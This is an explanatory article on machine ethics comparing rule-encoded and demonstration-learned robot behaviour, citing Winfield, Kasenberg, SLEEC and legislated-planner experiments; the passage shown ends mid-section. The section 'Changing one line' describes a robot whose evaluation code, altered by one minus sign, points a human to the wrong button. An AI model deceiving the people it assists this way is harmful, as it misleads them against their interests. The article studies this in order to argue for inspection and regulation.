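# Teaching robots ethical behaviour: learning from human demonstration or encoding rules

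## Norms, encoded rules and demonstrations

A robot that works among people has to behave acceptably as well as do its job. A hospital courier robot, for example, has to deliver parcels on time without pushing patients aside. The field that studies this problem is called machine ethics. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 machines with some ethics built in or designed on paper, describes the field as a combination of computer science and moral philosophy. Engineers have two main ways to make a robot behave acceptably. They can write the standards down as rules and have the robot check its actions against them, or they can record what people do and have the robot infer from the recordings how to act.

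Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a parcel down an office corridor where two people stand talking. The shortest path runs between them, but there is just enough room to go behind one of them.

With encoded rules, an engineer anticipates this situation and writes a rule such as "When two people stand face to face within two metres of each other, treat the floor between them as closed. If no other path is wide enough, stop and wait." The robot's software detects the people, estimates which way they are facing and lists the paths it could take. It discards the paths that cross the closed floor and picks the shortest of the rest. Anyone who opens the file can read the rule that made the robot go round.

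Engineers can also teach the robot by demonstration, without writing a rule about conversations. They film people walking past others who are talking, or someone steers the robot past such groups by remote control a few hundred times. A learning program then adjusts a neural network until it produces paths like the demonstrators' in similar corridors. The robot will probably go round a conversation if the demonstrators did, but it may also learn to cut through if they did that whenever they were in a hurry.

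### What a norm is

A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, such as "Don't walk between people who are talking." This expectation separates a norm from a habit. Most people in an office may walk down the corridor at about the same speed out of habit, but nobody minds a colleague who walks more slowly.

In *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (Robohub, 2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle writes that norms provide guidance, predictability and coordination. In the corridor, the two talkers don't have to step back each time somebody approaches, because they can count on that person to go round them. They would have to keep watching a robot without that norm, even if it never touched anyone.

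Norms can be legal, social, cultural or moral. A legal norm is one that a public authority lays down and can enforce, such as a fire regulation that a robot breaks by parking in an escape route. The rule about conversations is a social norm, which the group enforces with looks and complaints. A cultural norm, such as how close one may politely pass a stranger, belongs to one community and may differ in the next. People treat a moral norm, such as the norm against injuring someone to save time, as binding whatever the law or local custom. One act can break several of these at once (knocking a man over is illegal, rude and wrong), but an engineer could read the fire regulation in a text and would mostly have to learn a city's polite passing distance from what its inhabitants do.

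Robots would need a lot of knowledge to follow norms as people do. Malle speculates that people know more social and moral norms than words of their native language. They also know when breaking a norm is acceptable, for example because another norm overrides it. If someone running with a defibrillator goes between two people who are talking, they don't hold it against her. But Malle expects robots in the near future to have specific roles in limited settings, so each would need fewer norms. A robot that works only in a senior home, for example, wouldn't need the norms of a kindergarten.

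### Situations, actions, policies and rewards

In robotics, the *situation* is all the information the robot has at a given moment, including its camera images, its map, its speed and the people it has detected. An *action* is something it can do next, such as turning, slowing down or speaking. A *policy* maps each situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The probability that the robot takes action a in situation s is written π(a | s). Every robot that acts has a policy in this sense, whether an engineer wrote it or training produced it.

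A *reward function* gives situations or actions a numerical score, and a learning robot tries to maximise its total score over the whole task. Suppose the delivery robot loses one point for every second of delay and five points for crossing between two people who are talking. If going round them takes three seconds longer, the robot loses three points by going round and five by cutting through, so it goes round. If going round takes eight seconds longer, it cuts through.

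A delivery robot may be right to accept a small rudeness to save time, since people make the same trade, but running over someone's foot is plainly wrong, however late the parcel. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguish hard constraints, which the machine must never violate, from soft constraints, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. They compare this to the distinction in ethics between absolute duties and prima facie duties, which stronger duties can outweigh. A machine will break a soft constraint if the reward for doing so is large enough.

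According to the same paper, norms also range from the very specific ("Obey posted speed limits") to the abstract ("Never cause harm to a human being"). A robot can use a map and a speedometer to check whether it is obeying a speed limit. To comply with the norm against harm, it has to predict how its actions will affect people, and somebody has to decide what counts as harm.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

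The standard terms for the two approaches come from Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005), which divided the field into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues quote the usual definitions in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (2021). Top-down design turns an explicit theory of moral behaviour into algorithms, bottom-up design trains or evolves agents until their behaviour resembles praiseworthy human conduct, and a hybrid uses both.

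These categories cover more than the choice in the corridor. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, Wallach (2007) describes a top-down machine as one whose control architecture is a comprehensive ethical theory, such as the golden rule, utilitarianism or the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A rule about two people in a corridor is much narrower, but a robot following it also goes from a stated standard to an action. Wallach's bottom-up methods include learning from people, of which demonstration is one form, as well as simulated evolution and trial and error. The designer sets up an environment for the agent to explore and rewards it for praiseworthy behaviour.

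The philosopher James Moor proposed a different division in 2006, based on how a machine comes to behave well. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design, such as a cash machine with built-in checks that make it pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor's example is Asimov's fictional robots, which consult their three laws before acting. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the prime example.

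Moor's distinction between explicit and implicit agents doesn't match the distinction between encoded rules and learned behaviour. Engineers programmed the cash machine's checks, but Moor counts it as an implicit agent. He also allows that an explicit agent might acquire its ethical knowledge through neural network training.

Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between implicit and explicit ethical agents. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) object that Moor's version requires people to inspect the machine's internal logic, which is often opaque in complex systems. By their definition, an agent meets an expectation implicitly if the agent cannot violate it. To count as explicit, an agent must pass a test that an outside observer could apply: some theory of which actions are ethical predicts the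 agent's behaviour better than any other known theory does, but nobody can guarantee that the agent will always choose those actions.

Dyrkolbotn and his co-authors therefore class an unmanned vehicle as implicitly ethical if it is fitted with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a module that blocks forbidden actions. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2025) calls his own robot, which tests predicted outcomes against a hard-wired rule, explicitly ethical. His robot probably would not pass the 2018 test, because Dyrkolbotn and his co-authors also count a machine as implicitly ethical if it merely picks the best-scoring outcome from a table of numbers.

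The disagreement also matters for legal liability. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would treat an implicit agent that breaks a norm as a defective product. They think product liability doesn't fit explicit agents, and that the law would need something closer to a standard of due care for the machine's own decisions. Oddly, under their definition, a robot so reliable that its maker can guarantee its good conduct no longer counts as explicitly ethical.

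### Where the norm comes from and how the robot stores it

The terms top-down and bottom-up can also mislead. Winfield reverses them in his notes for a June 2025 talk, which he posted that July. He reports that the 2005 paper by Allen and colleagues calls training "top down" and rules "bottom up", and so he describes his own rule-based work as all bottom-up. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) treat the pair as something similar to a third contrast, between teaching machines defensible ethical principles and teaching them what people happen to prefer.

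Other authors use "top-down" and "bottom-up" in the usual direction but still mean different things by them. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) presents bottom-up learning as learning from experience without explicit constraints, which makes "learned" and "not written down" sound like the same property. Yet *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* discusses what top-down approaches involve in training an AI to behave ethically, so a top-down norm need not be hand-written code. Tolmeijer and colleagues found a related fault in some of the classifications that followed the 2005 paper. One of these put the technical approach and the ethical theory into a single category.

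Separating the source of a norm from the way the robot stores it makes much of this clearer. The norm can come from a designer who decided on it or from people whose conduct the robot observed. The robot can store it as a rule that a person can read or in the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Either source can go with either form of storage, as the corridor example shows.

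| Source of the norm | Stored as a readable rule | Stored in network weights |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | An engineer writes "do not cross between people who are talking" | An engineer deducts points for crossing in a simulator, and trial and error yields a network that goes round |
| Observed people | A program analyses recordings of passers-by and outputs the rule that they keep out of the space between talkers | A network trained on the recordings reproduces the paths that passers-by took |

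Encoding rules usually means writing a designer's norm in readable form, and learning from demonstration usually means storing observed conduct in network weights. But a designer's norm can also be stored in weights, and observed conduct can be written in readable form. For example, Wallach's agent that earns rewards for praiseworthy behaviour learns bottom-up, but somebody has to decide beforehand what earns the reward. If an engineer decides, the standard is as much the engineer's as a written rule would be, and it is harder to find afterwards.

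In the opposite case, the norm comes from people and is then put into readable form. The program GenEth, for instance, derives a stated principle from cases that ethicists have judged. Robohub also reports that the roboticist AJung Moon was developing a method to determine the norms of particular groups and program robots to follow them. Her test case was a delivery robot that needs the same lift as a waiting person.

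Where a norm comes from and how a robot stores it are separate questions, and arguments for encoding rules or for learning from demonstration often address only one of them. The *Qualified defense* argues that top-down design makes a machine's behaviour more predictable and its decisions easier to scrutinise. Both benefits seem to depend on how the robot stores the norm, and a readable rule extracted from recordings of passers-by would share much of them. The objection that a software engineer should not decide how nurses and patients treat one another is about the norm's source, and it applies to a reward function as much as to a rulebook. Malle's view that a robot should learn the norms of its community also leaves open how the robot stores them.

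Real systems blur both distinctions. Engineers choose whom to record and which recordings to discard, so they influence what the robot learns from observed conduct. Even a readable rule about "people who are talking" often relies on a neural network to detect whether people are talking.

All this has become a practical matter because engineers now train many robots on human demonstrations. The common design is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. It learns largely from recordings of people performing the task or steering the robot through it. Explicit ethical reasoning has hardly been used outside the laboratory. Winfield wrote in 2025 that no ethical robots were in real-world use and that he expected none for some years. So a robot may learn much of its conduct towards people from recordings made for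 another purpose. For example, a recording meant to teach a robot to clear tables also captures how the demonstrator moved around diners, if any were present.

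## How a robot decides by encoded rules

Winfield's robots illustrate rule encoding well because he and his colleagues put them in situations where a written rule determined who came to harm. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes the Ethical Layer, an add-on to an ordinary robot controller. The controller sets a goal, such as taking a package to room 221, breaks it into tasks, such as opening a door, and turns the tasks into movements. The Ethical Layer checks what the controller is about to do and can overrule it.

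### The Ethical Layer

Vanderelst and Winfield tested the layer on two NAO robots, which are humanoids about 60 cm tall. One robot carried the layer. The other had only basic obstacle avoidance and stood in for a human. The floor had two marked locations, A and B, and the experimenters declared one of them dangerous. About once a second, the layer went through this loop:

1. It lists candidate actions. From the direction of the stand-in's gaze, it infers whether the stand-in is making for A or B, and it assumes a straight path. The candidates are going to A, going to B, or going to one of three points along that path.
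2. It simulates each candidate by projecting both robots forward at their current speeds. If they come within half a metre of each other, the simulation stops them both, as their obstacle avoidance would in reality.
3. It scores where each robot ends up, then combines the two scores into one number.
4. It compares the candidates. If the best beats the worst by more than 0.2, the layer sends the robot to the best one's location. Otherwise it leaves the controller alone.

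The score for each robot depends only on d, its final distance in metres from the dangerous location:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot that ends up on the dangerous spot scores about 0.08, one that stops 25 cm away scores 0.5, and one that stops 50 cm away scores 0.92. The layer combines the robot's score with the stand-in's using rules that Vanderelst and Winfield modelled on Asimov's three laws, under which a robot must first keep humans from harm, then obey them, then protect itself. If the stand-in has given no order and its predicted score is above 0.75, the layer adds the two scores together. Otherwise it uses only the stand-in's score, so the robot's own safety doesn't affect the result.

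*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) reports four experiments that tested that order of priority and shows five trials of each. Left to itself, the robot avoided a dangerous destination, but it went there when the stand-in ordered it to. When the stand-in walked towards danger, the robot stepped into its path, even though this brought the robot closer to the danger than the stand-in was. If the robot had been ordered elsewhere, it disobeyed until it had stopped the stand-in, then carried out the order.

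The layer can also forbid an action, although in these experiments it only substituted a new destination. Because it is separate from the controller, engineers can inspect and verify it on its own. But it evaluates actions only by their predicted results, so engineers have to restate every norm as a score on outcomes. That is easy for some norms. For example, a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine could accept a refusal as long as the predicted harm stays below a threshold. It is less clear how to score a broken promise that leaves nobody worse off.

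### The robot and the hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) applies an earlier version of the loop to a harder case, in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. Each of the robot's four possible actions gets two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the human, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
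|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in |

Under the rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the human. Here the robot's choice affects her safety, so it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her. If the rule had simply forbidden collisions, the robot would have let her fall.

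Winfield and his colleagues then ran the scenario with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 cm square. Robot A had the loop. Robot H, the stand-in for the human, could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. Every half second, a laptop connected to A simulated about 30 possible actions, each ten seconds into the future. On its own, A steered round the hole every time. When H was present, A left its route and cut in front of H. H's collision avoidance turned it away from the hole, and A continued to its goal. Winfield and colleagues report success in every run but don't give the number of runs.

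Next they added a second stand-in for a human, with both stand-ins heading for the hole from equal distances. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield reports that over 33 runs A rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. A had enough time to rescue one, but the videos showed that it sometimes set off towards one stand-in, turned towards the other almost at once, and reached neither.

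A dithered because it evaluated its options afresh every half second and kept no record of having started a rescue. When both stand-ins were in equal danger, a small change in position could reverse the ranking of its options. A succeeded in 19 runs only because no two runs began in exactly the same way, so it often detected danger to one stand-in slightly before the other. The problem recurred with the NAO robots. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018), Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive" and reports that it moved towards one stand-in and then switched to the other in three of five trials.

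The team could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but decided against it, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule and partly because they wanted to see what would happen in a balanced dilemma. That is partly reasonable, but the runs with no rescue seem to have resulted as much from the robot switching between the two as from its lack of a preference. Instructing the robot to finish any rescue it began would probably have saved someone in most of those runs, and it requires much less moral theory than deciding whose life comes first.

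In another trial, Vanderelst and Winfield found a fault that nobody had predicted. They sent two stand-ins towards different dangerous locations at different speeds. A sensible rescuer would stop the faster one first and then go back for the slower one, but the robot went for the slower one. Its layer picked the single action with the best combined score for the two people, and the candidates never included stopping one person and then the other. Vanderelst and Winfield admit that one could call this behaviour unethical, and they recommend formal verification of the layer's software to catch such unexpected behaviour before a robot goes into use.

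The robot's decision also depends on what it assumes about people. By default, it treats the stand-in for a person as unaware of the danger. In some of the experiments that Winfield describes, the robot could first call out "danger!" If the stand-in answered that it had understood, the robot reclassified it as responsible and let it walk on. The same rule could therefore lead the robot to rescue the stand-in or leave it alone, depending on one entry in the robot's model of it.

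### Changing one line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used almost the same equipment to show that a helpful robot differs little from a harmful one. Their scenario was a shell game, in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball, with help from a robot that can see through the cups. In the laboratory version, two large buttons on the floor replaced the cups, and a robot pressed a button by walking onto it. The experimenters told the helper which button was correct, but not the stand-in for the human, which set off towards one of them without knowing.

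The helper had five candidate actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point at the left or right button. Its simulation assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed. As before, the layer scored each party by its final distance, this time from the wrong button. The experimenters then ran three versions of the program, which differed in a single line:

- With the total set to the human's score, the helper waved and pointed to the correct button whenever the human headed for the wrong one, and otherwise left the human alone.
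- With the total set to the helper's own score, it walked to the correct button itself and ignored the human.
- With the total set to minus the human's score, it pointed to the wrong button whenever the human was about to choose correctly. If the human was already going wrong, it did nothing.

The third helper gained nothing by this, because it never went to the correct button itself. All three helpers used the same predictions about what the human wanted and how the human would react. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that anyone who builds a robot that can help people in this way has also built most of a robot that can cheat them. They consider requiring a secure server to confirm the robot's ethical rules before it runs, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, so they want regulation and legislation.

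Someone who can edit a robot's explicit rules can reverse its behaviour by adding a minus sign to the evaluation code. This is a real weakness, but learning robots share it, since whoever controls the training can reverse the sign of the reward function. The change is easier to make with explicit rules because nobody has to retrain the robot. It is also easier to find, because an inspector who reads the code will see the minus sign. In a neural network, the same malicious change would show up only in tests of the robot's behaviour, if at all. An inspector needs access to the code, however, and the right to demand it has to come from law.

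### Rules with stated exceptions

Asimov's laws contain very little detail. A robot in somebody's home needs rules about meals, falls and privacy, and most of those rules have exceptions. One format for such rules, SLEEC, includes exceptions in its grammar. The name stands for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that the rules express. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that SLEEC rules govern how a robot responds to particular conditions and do not change its overall goals.

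The basic pattern is "when this happens, then do that", often with a time limit. The word "unless" introduces an exception, called a defeater, which cancels the response and may replace it with another. In an example from *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), a robot must examine a patient within five minutes of meeting them, unless the patient is stressed, in which case it must not examine them for two minutes.

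Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out how to get from a principle to a rule of this kind. Their running example is a care robot from a project called ALMI, which helps a person with mild impairments to cook pasta and calls for help if she falls. Ethicists, lawyers, developers and users first agree on the principles that apply, such as respect for autonomy. No sensor detects autonomy, so they pick something observable to represent it, here whether the user agrees to a call for help. Then they match this to a capability of the robot, such as speech recognition. If the robot lacks the capability, they have to add it or think again about the rule. Three of the resulting rules are, in plain words:

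- When it is time for a meal, tell the user within ten minutes, unless she is busy, in which case remind her later.
- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When someone is lying on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not agree, in which case do not call during that time.

Each rule looks sensible, but the last two can contradict each other. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and then the smoke alarm goes off. The alarm rule requires a call within two minutes, but the fall rule still forbids one. Calinescu and colleagues report that a model checker, a program that searches through the possible sequences of events, finds this conflict before anyone switches the robot on. Other software checks whether a rule set fails to prevent a known harm or stops the robot from doing its job.

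Software can find the contradiction, but people have to choose how to resolve it, and that choice is a moral one. Calinescu and his co-authors suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute, so that it ends before any alarm deadline can expire. But then a woman who has fallen and refused help has her refusal protected for one minute instead of several. Adding "unless the smoke alarm sounds" to the ban would also make the rules consistent, while leaving her wishes intact in the ordinary case.

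Rules that contain "unless" can become ambiguous when translated into logic. Suppose a care robot must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. If the user is both undressed and highly distressed, the last exception should apply. But some earlier translations treated "unless" as a plain "or". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that with two exceptions, the meaning then depends on how the clauses are grouped. The robot could be excused from the original duty when either exception holds, or only when both do. The paper replaces "unless" with an explicit chain of if, then and else, which a computer can read in only one way.

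Someone still has to think of each exception in advance, which is why critics call encoded rules brittle. The robot also has to recognise when an exception applies, and a condition such as "highly distressed", though easy to write into a rule, is hard to detect with a camera.

### Law as a limit on plans

In the Bristol experiments, an overhead tracking system gave the robots everyone's position, and the experimenters specified where the danger was. The Legislated Planner instead had to work out positions from a camera image. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, tested it on a simulated robot arm that pushes a 9 cm cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each about 13 cm wide. The centre cell is off limits. Each task is to push the cube to the cell opposite its starting point across the centre, so the direct route always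 runs through the off-limits cell.

The planner repeats a loop much like Winfield's. It builds a tree of possible pushes, up to three deep. A world model, which is a neural network trained to predict the effects of actions, forecasts the result of each push. Smaller trained components, called probes, extract the cube's position and the colour of a signal from that forecast. A legal reasoner then checks whether the predicted position is allowed, and the planner removes pushes that lead to illegal positions. The arm makes the first push of the best remaining plan, and the loop starts again.

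The reasoner uses defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and "defeasible" means that a rule holds unless a stated exception or a stronger rule overrides it. One rule forbids the centre cell. Another permits it while the signal is green, and the engineers have ranked this permission above the ban. The signal turns green only if the arm has first pushed the cube to a checkpoint without crossing the centre. A further rule requires the robot to remove the cube if it is in the centre illegally. Winfield's two-branch rule has no equivalent. Other researchers have used this logic to check simulated vehicles against traffic rules.

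Waldner and his co-authors compared three ways of treating a predicted violation, running 400 episodes for each. A planner that ignored the law got the cube to its goal 99.8% of the time but obeyed the law in only about 11% of episodes. A second planner counted each violation as a loss of half a cell of progress, and broke the law whenever it would gain more than that. A third, which removed illegal pushes, obeyed the law in 64.7% of episodes and reached the goal in 66.2%. It did respond to the signal, pushing the cube into the centre at 7.4% of opportunities when the centre was forbidden and 53.5% when it was permitted.

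The rules were also easy to change, and changing them didn't require retraining the world model. In a second experiment, the engineers added a law midway through each episode that ordered the cube back to its starting cell, and they switched the signal so that any permission to be in the centre lapsed. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 episodes, usually with a permission that had been valid until then. In 114 of those 152, it left by the next step, as its duty to leave required. It returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 episodes.

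Still, compliance was only 64.7%, even though the planner discards every action it judges illegal. Most of the shortfall comes from perception. When Waldner and colleagues gave the planner the cube's true position instead of the probes' estimate, compliance rose to 93%. The combined error of the world model and probes averaged 3.1 cm, and in the worst 1% of pushes it exceeded 19 cm, more than the width of a cell. The reasoner therefore applied its rules correctly, but to wrong positions. In 68 of the 129 cases where it ordered the cube out of the centre, the cube wasn't there. The ban was a hard constraint only on predicted positions, and the cube could end up somewhere else.

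Compliance rose considerably, to 88.7%, when the planner added a safety margin by treating the cube as 4 cm larger than it was. The cube also reached its goal more often. The largest errors are too big for such a margin to cover.

The second failure would remain even with perfect perception. "Keep the cube out of the centre cell" sounds exact. But an engineer has to decide whether the cube is in the cell when its midpoint crosses the line or when any corner does, and whether a brief crossing counts or only where the cube comes to rest. Waldner and his co-authors scored the same episodes under each reading of that one rule:

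| Treatment of predicted violations | Midpoint, at rest | Whole cube, at rest | Midpoint, entire path | Whole cube, entire path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 97.8% | 83.3% | 94.8% | 65.5% |
| Charged a price | 68.0% | 49.7% | 55.7% | 44.8% |
| Ignored | 35.2% | 13.0% | 13.8% | 11.3% |

So the same pushes by the same arm were 97.8% or 65.5% lawful, depending on a choice the rule doesn't specify. The corridor rule about two people talking has the same gap, since "the floor between them" could be a line or a strip a metre wide. Waldner and his colleagues propose that each rule come with the measurement its drafters had in mind, so that others can check the engineer's reading. They also observe that they only noticed the possible readings after building the environment and trying to enforce the rule in it, which a legislator drafting the text would never do.

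## The argument that encoded rules are brittle

A care home is much more complicated than the Legislated Planner's nine-square grid, and critics of rule encoding expect written rules to run into trouble there all the time. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can list all the exceptions to a useful norm in advance.
2. Sound norms conflict with one another.
3. Applying a norm takes perception and judgement that the norm itself doesn't supply.
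4. Robots that work among people will meet cases that nobody listed.

They conclude that a robot governed only by encoded rules will sometimes act wrongly.

In *Ethical Machines?* (2018), the philosopher Ariela Tubert argues that programmers struggle with ethical rules because a rule fits some contexts and not others, it sometimes has to give way, and people disagree about which rules are correct. Philosophers have tried to codify ethics since at least Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, and she thinks they are nowhere near a list that a programmer could use.

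### Exceptions that nobody listed

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known example in 1958. A rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of general rules "open texture". He argued that it arises partly because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and partly because they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. A council that bans vehicles to keep the park quiet has probably never weighed quiet against a child's fun in an electric toy car.

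Hart's critic Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. If veterans wanted to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, the truck would be a vehicle by any definition, but a ban on vehicles in the park probably wasn't meant for it. Hart thought rules were still useful despite their open texture, because most cases were clear and judges could use their discretion in the rest. A robot, however, has no judge to ask unless its engineers provide one.

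The same thing happens to a plausible rule for a care robot, "Never enter a bedroom without permission." Here are four situations a care home should expect, with the exceptions engineers might add for each.

| Situation | Addition to the rule | Exceptions so far |
|---|---|---|
| The smoke alarm sounds | Enter to look for the occupant, unless the door is hot | 2 |
| The occupant cries for help | Enter | 3 |
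| The robot hears a thud, and nobody answers when it calls | Enter, unless a nurse can be there within a minute | 5 |
| A woman has fallen, but sends the robot away because she is expecting her husband, who died years ago | Enter if she is hurt and too confused to realise it, unless the robot frightens her into trying to get up | 7 |

The exceptions also interact. If the smoke alarm sounds and a clear-headed woman tells the robot to stay out, it goes in anyway under the fire exception. That may be right, but the engineers have to decide, and if they want the robot to respect her refusal, they need an eighth exception.

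In this example, silence from the bedroom is a reason to stay out on an ordinary night, but a reason to go in after a thud. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy uses reversals like this to argue for moral particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on a supply of general principles. In one of his examples, you borrow a book from a friend, which is normally a reason to return it to her. Then you learn that she stole it from a library, and you now have no reason at all to return it to her. If the moral weight of any feature can change in this way, Dancy argues, no rule that gives a feature a fixed weight will be reliable.

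In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that however carefully someone writes down her moral outlook as a set of rules, she will meet cases where following them mechanically seems wrong to her. This can happen even if she hasn't changed her mind, because the rules may never have captured what she knew. This is the thesis that morality is uncodifiable. On McDowell's view, a good person has a sensitivity to what a situation requires, trained by her upbringing. That seems to support learning from people, but it doesn't show that a neural network trained on recordings acquires the same sensitivity.

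Dancy's reversals threaten rules less than they first appear to. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that a principle can include the condition that causes the reversal, as in "Return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it." The logician John Horty showed that a logic of defeasible rules can represent reasons that lose their force or change direction. The SLEEC rules already use "unless" to state exceptions, but only those their writers thought of.

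Engineers could also replace most of the list with one priority, such as "Protecting life overrides privacy." This leaves fewer gaps than a long list of conditions the robot can detect, because it covers the fire, the cry for help and the fall, as well as emergencies that nobody has imagined. But the robot then has to judge whether someone's life is at risk, which is much harder than checking whether an alarm is sounding, so it will often be unsure whether the principle applies.

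Another remedy is a default for unclear cases, such as "Stay at the door and call a nurse." A good default makes an incomplete list of rules tolerable where waiting does little harm. A robot that hears an odd noise from a bedroom can wait a minute for a nurse, but it may not have time to wait in a fire.

### Norms that conflict

If some norms are soft constraints, engineers have to decide how far a robot may depart from them, and which norm should take priority when two conflict. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) consider such conflicts normal in everyday life. Their method lets a robot suspend norms temporarily, and is designed to suspend the least important ones for the shortest time.

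They write each norm in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "at all future times" and "until" to ordinary logic. They also give it a weight. Their example is a simulated vacuum robot with four norms:

- Keep all rooms clean (weight 1).
- Don't talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5).
- Don't get damaged (weight 200).
- Don't injure people or allow them to be injured (weight 40,000).

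For each norm, software builds an automaton, a small machine that tracks whether events so far are compatible with the norm. At every time step, the robot chooses an ordinary action, such as moving or vacuuming, and also chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends one, that norm's automaton stays in its current state, as if the time step hadn't happened, and the robot pays the norm's weight. The total cost of a plan is

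cost = Σ γᵗ · (weights of the norms suspended at step t), with γ = 0.99

The factor γ makes later violations count slightly less, so a permanent violation has a finite cost. The robot picks a plan with the lowest expected cost. Without suspension, a planner would look for the plan most likely to satisfy every norm, which can fail even with a single norm. The person in the simulation keeps making messes and the robot has to recharge, so it can't keep the rooms clean at all times. Every plan therefore has zero chance of satisfying the norm, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. With suspension, the robot cleans for as long as it can, then docks.

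Kasenberg and Scheutz also gave the robot harder cases. When it finds a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate. The penalty for neglecting the cleaning that long is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97, compared with 200 for vacuuming the puddle. When it finds broken glass, the person has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step, so the expected penalty for ignoring the glass for one step is 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums the glass, even though this damages it.

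In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. Interrupting the call has an expected penalty of 3.96, because there is an 80% chance that the call is still going on when the robot arrives. Leaving the glass on the floor forever has a penalty of 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call, warns the person and never cleans up the glass.

That outcome depends heavily on γ. With γ = 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass for ever would be 200 instead of 100, so the robot would vacuum it up and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that discounting future wrongs is debatable. The weights also let the robot trade any norm against the others, including the norm against injury. To avoid one step of damage to itself, this robot would accept a one-off chance of just under 1 in 200 of injuring someone. A designer who wants the norm against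 injury to be a strict constraint would have to rank it above the others, however small the risk. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave such rankings to future work.

In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy described a "rulebook", a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule measures how badly a possible trajectory would violate it. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a rule of higher priority. Suppose that avoiding collisions ranks above staying in the lane, which ranks above comfort. A car will then cross the lane marking to avoid a pedestrian, but it won't cross for any gain in comfort. Engineers can leave pairs of rules unranked if they have no view on which matters more.

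Strict ranking has the opposite fault to weighting. If the vacuum robot always put its norm against injury first, it would wreck itself to remove a one-in-a-million risk of a cut foot. Designers can soften this by having the robot ignore risks below some threshold, but they then have to choose a number for the threshold, as they would for weights.

Both methods counter the charge that a rule-governed robot can't choose an action when its norms conflict. But neither provides the priorities among norms, and resolving conflicts takes much more computation as norms accumulate. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, each added norm doubles the number of combinations of kept and suspended norms that the robot can choose between at each step, so four norms give 16 combinations and twenty give more than a million. If Malle is right that people know more norms than words, this method could handle only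 a tiny fraction of those norms at once.

### Perception, judgement and narrow jobs

Even a complete and consistent set of rules has to be applied to particular situations. If a rule forbids a robot from entering a bedroom without permission, the robot has to decide whether a living room counts as a bedroom when a resident sleeps there on a sofa bed, and whether a wave through the open door counts as permission. Engineers can add definitions, but the robot then has to apply the terms in those definitions too. Immanuel Kant noticed in 1781 that this never ends, because applying a rule for applying rules also takes judgement.

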